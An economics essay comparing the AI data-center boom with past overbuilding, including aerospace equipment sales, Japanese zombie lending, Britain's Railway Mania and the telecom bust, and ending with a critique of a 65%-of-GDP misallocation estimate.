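A company may be right to finish a data center even when the project will lose money overall. Suppose it has spent $6 billion on a site that needs another $4 billion. It expected the finished site to be worth $12 billion, but demand has weakened and the site will be worth only $5 billion. The company will lose $5 billion on the whole project, but spending the remaining $4 billion will give it a site worth $5 billion, a gain of $1 billion. It should therefore finish the site unless someone offers more than $1 billion for it as it stands.

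Long-term contracts also keep capacity in use. A company with a ten-year lease owes the rent whether or not it uses the building, so it will run its chips for any customer who pays more than the cost of electricity and staff. This holds down the prices its competitors can charge.

Companies leaving an overbuilt industry often recover little of what their equipment cost. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) studied three aerospace plants in southern California that shrank after military orders collapsed at the end of the Cold War. The plants sold more than 20,000 lots of equipment for $18.7 million. For 127 of the more valuable lots, the study compared the sale price with the original price, adjusted for inflation and normal wear. On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of the adjusted price.

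The discount was larger for more specialized machines. By their estimates, a company that bought $100,000 of equipment and had to resell it immediately would get about $59,000 for forklifts, $38,000 for machine tools, and $17,000 for profilers, which are huge machines that cut parts of wings and fuselages. Other aerospace companies paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment, but they bought only a quarter of the equipment sold, by value. A wind tunnel that could reach 270 miles an hour went to a company that rented it to designers of bicycle helmets, most of whom needed only low speeds.

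The sales also came late. At the plant with the best records, production fell by about 75% over four years before the company decided to close it, and the sales began 13 months after that. One of the plants had earlier run at very low output for almost a decade without selling its equipment. Ramey and Shapiro thought waiting may have been sensible. Suppose a machine would sell for $28 today, and in two years would be worth $90 if demand recovered and $28 if it did not. At a discount rate of 10%, and ignoring storage costs, keeping it is worth more than selling it now if the chance of a recovery is more than about 10%.

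Workers lost much less than the owners of machines. A RAND study of Californian aerospace workers between 1989 and 1994 found that those who left their employer but kept working in the state earned 4% to 5% less on average. A quarter of them lost 15% or more.

The discount on used equipment depends partly on whether the whole industry is shrinking. Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation for Ramey and Shapiro on 391 sales of used aircraft between 1978 and 1991, when air travel was growing. The discount was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Similarly, a neocloud that failed in a good year could sell its chips to rivals for close to their full value. If many neoclouds lost their customers at once, the most likely buyers would have lost customers too.

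Recessions make it harder for capital to leave an overbuilt industry. Cui, Wright and Zhu (2023) report estimates that purchases of used capital make up 25% to 33% of all investment. Eisfeldt and Rampini (2006) found that companies sell one another less capital in recessions, although the gap between capital's best and worst uses seems to be wider then. *Capital Reallocation*, Eisfeldt and Shi's 2018 review of later research, reached the same conclusion. Tight credit is a likely reason. A machine may be worth $28 to its owner and $60 to a rival, but the owner won't sell if the rival can raise only $20.

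### Lenders who keep weak companies alive

Japan's experience in the 1990s shows how banks can further delay capital's exit from an industry. Share prices fell about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, commercial land later lost about half its value, and many companies could no longer repay their loans. International rules required banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, and writing off a bad loan used up some of that capital. A bank usually had to set aside 70% of the value of a loan it classified as at risk, but at most 15% if it eased the borrower's terms. Easing the terms of a $100 million loan therefore reduced the reserve by at least $55 million. Many banks kept lending to insolvent companies and hoped for a recovery or a government rescue.

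Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, called such borrowers zombies. To identify them, they calculated the least interest each listed company would have paid on extremely favorable terms, and assumed that banks were subsidizing any company that paid even less. By the early 2000s, about 30% of the listed companies they studied met this test, and these companies held about 15% of the assets. They left profits out of the definition because including them would have automatically made industries with many zombies look weak.

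Zombie companies kept workers and customers that stronger rivals could have taken. This held wages up and prices down, so healthy companies had less reason to expand. Caballero and colleagues estimated that investment by healthy companies was 4% to 36% lower per year, depending on the industry, than if zombies had stayed as rare as before.

A slump in the industry may explain part of that link, because it produces zombies and discourages healthy companies at the same time. Peek and Chakraborty also point out in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* that some of the companies may have been short of money but well run. A loan that helped such a company reorganize could be a good use of capital.

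### Britain's Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. The existing lines were paying rising dividends, interest rates were low, and promoters proposed hundreds of new lines, each of which needed Parliament's approval. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, describes how building lagged behind share prices. An index of railway shares peaked at 167.9 in July 1845, then fell, with only brief rebounds, to 60.5 in October 1849. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, in a year when the whole government spent about £50 million. Odlyzko estimates that the railways had about twice as many construction laborers that year as the British Army had soldiers.

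| Year | Miles Parliament approved | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Investors paid for railway shares in instalments, which explains part of the lag. A new railway asked for a small deposit, typically less than 10% of the share's full price, and called for the rest as it built the line. If a buyer had paid £5 toward a £50 share and investors then valued the fully paid share at £55, the part-paid share rose to £10, doubling the buyer's money. If investors later valued the fully paid share at only £40, the owner had lost the £5 and still owed £45 for a share worth £40.

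Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that partly paid shares amplified the boom by magnifying investors' gains and letting many projects raise money at once. At the peak, nearly 200 new railways had listed on the stock market, but the deposits paid on their shares would have fully funded fewer than 20. The railways' later calls on shareholders for more money pushed prices down.

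Railway companies abandoned many of their plans. Parliament approved almost 9,800 miles of line between 1844 and 1848, but by 1851 the network had grown by only about half that. Once a company had spent heavily on a line, though, its shareholders preferred a small return on a finished railway to nothing, as with the half-built data center. Even in 1850, when share prices were close to their lowest, investment was higher than in any year before 1845.

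The finished railway lines earned very little. The table compares what promoters told investors with typical results, using figures from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) and his earlier study.

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £35,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,250 |
| Running costs, as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |
| Yearly profit | £1,200 | £625 |
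| Return on the money spent | 6.0% | 1.8% |

In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey from which investors could have worked out that the railway industry as a whole would earn meager profits. Most shareholders instead blamed falling share prices on companies' calls for them to pay more on their shares, and expected prices to recover once building stopped. Company accounts helped to hide the problem. A railway that had opened 250 miles might count the revenue from all of them but pay dividends only on the capital behind 150, because the shares for an unfinished branch earned nothing until the whole branch opened. The dividends therefore made the business look much healthier than it was. Share prices reached their low in 1849, after companies had slashed their dividends and investigators had exposed accounting fraud by George Hudson, the most powerful man in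 the industry.

Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, questions whether the shares were too expensive. He compared the established railways with twenty large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. After he adjusted for risk, dividends and later dividend growth, railway shares were not significantly more expensive in any week. Without the adjustment for later growth, they were more expensive for between 31 and 110 weeks. Investors in 1845 could not have known that growth, although they may have forecast it well. The study also leaves out the new railways, where speculation was most intense. Construction continued whether or not the shares were overpriced. If Campbell is right, investors in the Mania committed capital at fair prices and then could not get it back out.

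Britain's railway lines lasted, and in 1914 the country had about 20,000 miles of them. The historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network that he believes could have given the same service with 13,000. Railway investment up to 1913 came to about 60% of a year's GDP, and Odlyzko (2016) calculates in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* that Casson's network would have saved a quarter of it, or about 15% of GDP. Odlyzko doubts that government planners would have done better in the 1840s, because most people then wanted straight lines between big cities, and those lines turned out to be costly mistakes.

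### The telecommunications bust

American telecoms companies overbuilt in a similar way after a 1996 law opened their markets to more competition. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and trace both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. Many forecasts were badly wrong, including the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. New long-distance fiber networks alone cost about $100 billion.

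Much of that money went to duplicating other companies' work. Gerena quotes a consultant who remembered companies in Washington, D.C., each laying fiber beside what another had buried a month earlier. They dug up so many streets that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches.

When the telecoms industry collapsed, companies around the world had built up more than $1 trillion of debt. Their shares lost $4 trillion of value and their capital spending halved (Noam, 2006). WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Spending fell much faster than it had on the railways because telecoms companies had raised most of their money through loans and bonds, and lenders could halt construction by refusing to renew them. The railways could still call on shareholders for money those shareholders had promised years before.

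Buyers got the networks cheaply. The Iridium satellite phone system cost about $6 billion, and private investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to the Australian consultancy Caslon. That is less than half a cent on the dollar, far below the 28 cents that aerospace equipment fetched. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed debts of about $12 billion.

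Bankruptcy cancelled the debts but left the cables in the ground. Suppose a network cost $1 billion, and its owner needs $100 million a year to earn 10%. A buyer who gets it out of bankruptcy for $50 million needs only $5 million a year for the same return, and can charge far less than a rival that is still paying for its own network. Each bankruptcy therefore made the next one more likely. McLeodUSA, a phone company once worth more than $5 billion, went bankrupt in 2002 and again in 2005.

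In September 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber they had installed. That figure exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of laying a cable is the digging. A company that opens a trench therefore puts in many more strands than it needs, and it can start using the spare ones years later for a small part of the original cost.

Demand eventually caught up, as Croucher noted, but many of the builders had gone by then. The internet traffic claim gives a rough idea of the delay. A company that believed the claim for two years would have built about 39 times the capacity it needed, then waited a little over five years for real traffic to fill its network. By then the industry had stabilized, which Noam dates to 2004.

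### Can a bubble pay for useful things?

The railways and the fiber are the usual examples in the argument that bubbles do some good. The investor and economist William Janeway argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that new technologies need expensive experiments and networks. Careful investors would not finance these, because nobody can calculate the profits in advance and rivals will copy whatever works, but speculators do. Janeway thinks the outcome depends on whether the bubble leaves something productive behind and whether it stays out of the banking system.

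*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. At that rate, if a network cost $100 million and created $1 billion of value, its builder would receive only $37 million. No careful investor would pay for it, even though society would be $900 million better off, but an investor who wrongly expected to make a fortune would build it.

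Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found some evidence for this in 2013. Start-ups that first raised venture capital when investors were enthusiastic went bankrupt more often than others. Among start-ups that went public, though, these were worth more when they listed and produced more patents, which were cited more often. Investors seem to have backed riskier ideas when money was plentiful.

This is a good defense of some speculation, but not all of it. Nordhaus measured an average across innovations, but a third railway between the same two towns creates much less value than the first. In Harford's article, the historian William Quinn blames the railway bubble for a badly designed British network that still causes problems. If careful investors build too little because others capture the benefit, a government could subsidize the useful part directly, though this has its own risks, as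 Odlyzko's doubts about railway planners suggest.

Shareholders occasionally do well too. Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but the lines investors had paid for later proved profitable, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). That success helped convince people in the 1840s that a fall in prices was temporary.

Quinn takes some comfort from the view that a burst bubble does limited harm when banks stay out of it, as he thinks they did in the 1840s. But Odlyzko reports that Britain came close to a financial meltdown in the autumn of 1847, and that many people blamed this partly on the railways' demand for money.

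### AI's chips, buildings and power

AI spending is large, but it is smaller relative to the economy than railway spending was during Britain's Railway Mania. The four big hyperscalers expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about 2.3% of American GDP, and some of that will go abroad. British railway spending in 1847 was about 7% of GDP. Croucher reported that forecasts cited by the ECB put the total capital spending of America's biggest technology companies at about $5.5 trillion by 2030. That would be about 17% of a year's GDP, compared with more than a quarter for the whole Mania.

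Lenders supply a growing share of the money, because most hyperscalers now spend more cash than their operations bring in. The ECB warned that a debt-financed boom could end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy. After a bust, lenders who refuse to refinance can stop construction quickly, as in telecoms, but lenders who want to avoid admitting losses can keep weak companies going, as in Japan.

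Suppliers could also keep struggling companies in business. If a chipmaker owns shares in a struggling neocloud, letting it fail means writing off the shares and losing a customer, so the chipmaker has a reason to put in more money. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about financing its customers, but that promise will be harder to keep when an important customer is in trouble.

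AI differs most from railways and fiber in how quickly its main asset ages, since even the hyperscalers write chips off within six years. Suppose the industry has twice the capacity it needs, demand stays flat, and nobody builds more until the surplus is gone. If a sixth of the original equipment wears out each year, that will take three years.

| Asset | Assumed life | Capacity lost each year | Time until the surplus is gone |
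|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5 years | 20% | 2.5 years |
| Fiber | 25 years | 4% | 12.5 years |
| Railway track and earthworks | 50 years | 2% | 25 years |

A surplus of chips would therefore disappear much sooner than a surplus of fiber, even if demand did not grow, but investors would be left with little of value. If demand took five years to return, fiber with a 25-year life would have 20 years of use left, while the chips would be at the end of their useful life. The productive-bubble argument is weaker for chips than for tracks or cables because later users will not inherit the chips.

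A bust would hurt chipmakers first. In the example, they would sell nothing for two and a half years. Their suppliers could adapt more easily than most, because factories that make AI chips and memory can also make parts for phones and computers, and memory is scarce now.

Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips but make up less of the cost. Jensen Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. If the total is $55 billion, and in a slump the Nvidia equipment sells for 28 cents on the dollar, as aerospace equipment did, while everything else sells for 70 cents, the owner would recover about $24 billion, or 43% of the cost. The Nvidia equipment may sell for even less, because chips lose value so quickly.

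A grid connection is probably the easiest part to reuse, because any factory or ordinary cloud business can use the electricity. New connections take years to obtain, so existing ones should hold much of their value. The building is more like the aerospace wind tunnel, because another AI company would pay for its heavy cooling and wiring but a warehouse operator would not.

Misallocated capital also raises costs for people outside the industry. Croucher cites research that found data centers push up electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. If a bust closed some data centers, part of the benefit of reallocating capital would be cheaper power for everyone else.

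### Testing the 65% estimate

Julien Garran, a partner at the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership, made the best-known estimate of misallocated capital in the AI boom. He put it at 65% of American GDP, according to DW's *AI bubble about to pop as returns on investment fall short?* (2025). That was about $20 trillion at the time. By his estimate, it was four times the housing excess before the 2008 crisis and 17 times the dot-com bust.

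DW did not explain the method, but MarketWatch reported in October 2025 that Garran compares companies' borrowing costs with economic growth and treats money they borrowed too cheaply as misallocated. The total includes housing, offices, venture capital and crypto tokens as well as AI, so it is wrong to quote it as the amount wasted on AI.

| Amount | Share of a year's GDP |
|---|---|
| Garran's estimate | 65% |
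| British railway investment up to 1913 | About 60% |
| Rise in the market value of AI-related shares, late 2022 to late 2025 | About 56% |
| Forecast spending by the biggest technology companies by 2030 | About 17% |
| Housing excess before 2008, implied by Garran's ratio | About 16% |
| Avoidable part of British railway investment | About 15% |
| Dot-com excess, implied by Garran's ratio | About 4% |
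| Spending by the four big hyperscalers, 2023 to 2025 | Under 3% |

The closest modern match is the rise in AI-related shares, which DW put at $17.5 trillion. But a rise in share prices uses up no steel, chips or labor. If the shares fall back, the economy still has the same buildings and machines, though some investors lose money that others may have gained by selling in time. Capital is misallocated only when money is spent on real resources, and the hyperscalers had spent roughly $800 billion in the three years before Garran's estimate appeared.

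Garran's method also treats cheap borrowing as proof of waste. But a company can borrow cheaply because savers have a lot to lend, and then invest the money well. Companies can also waste their own profits, and until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their AI spending from profits.

If a third of the $5.5 trillion that the biggest spenders are expected to invest by 2030 went into capacity that never earned anything, the waste would be about $1.8 trillion, or 6% of GDP. By Garran's own ratio, that would be larger than the dot-com excess and a little over a third of the housing excess. The one-third share is only a guess, and chips that earn a low return are not a total loss. For AI alone to reach Garran's figure, companies would have to waste more than three times the full $5.5 trillion.
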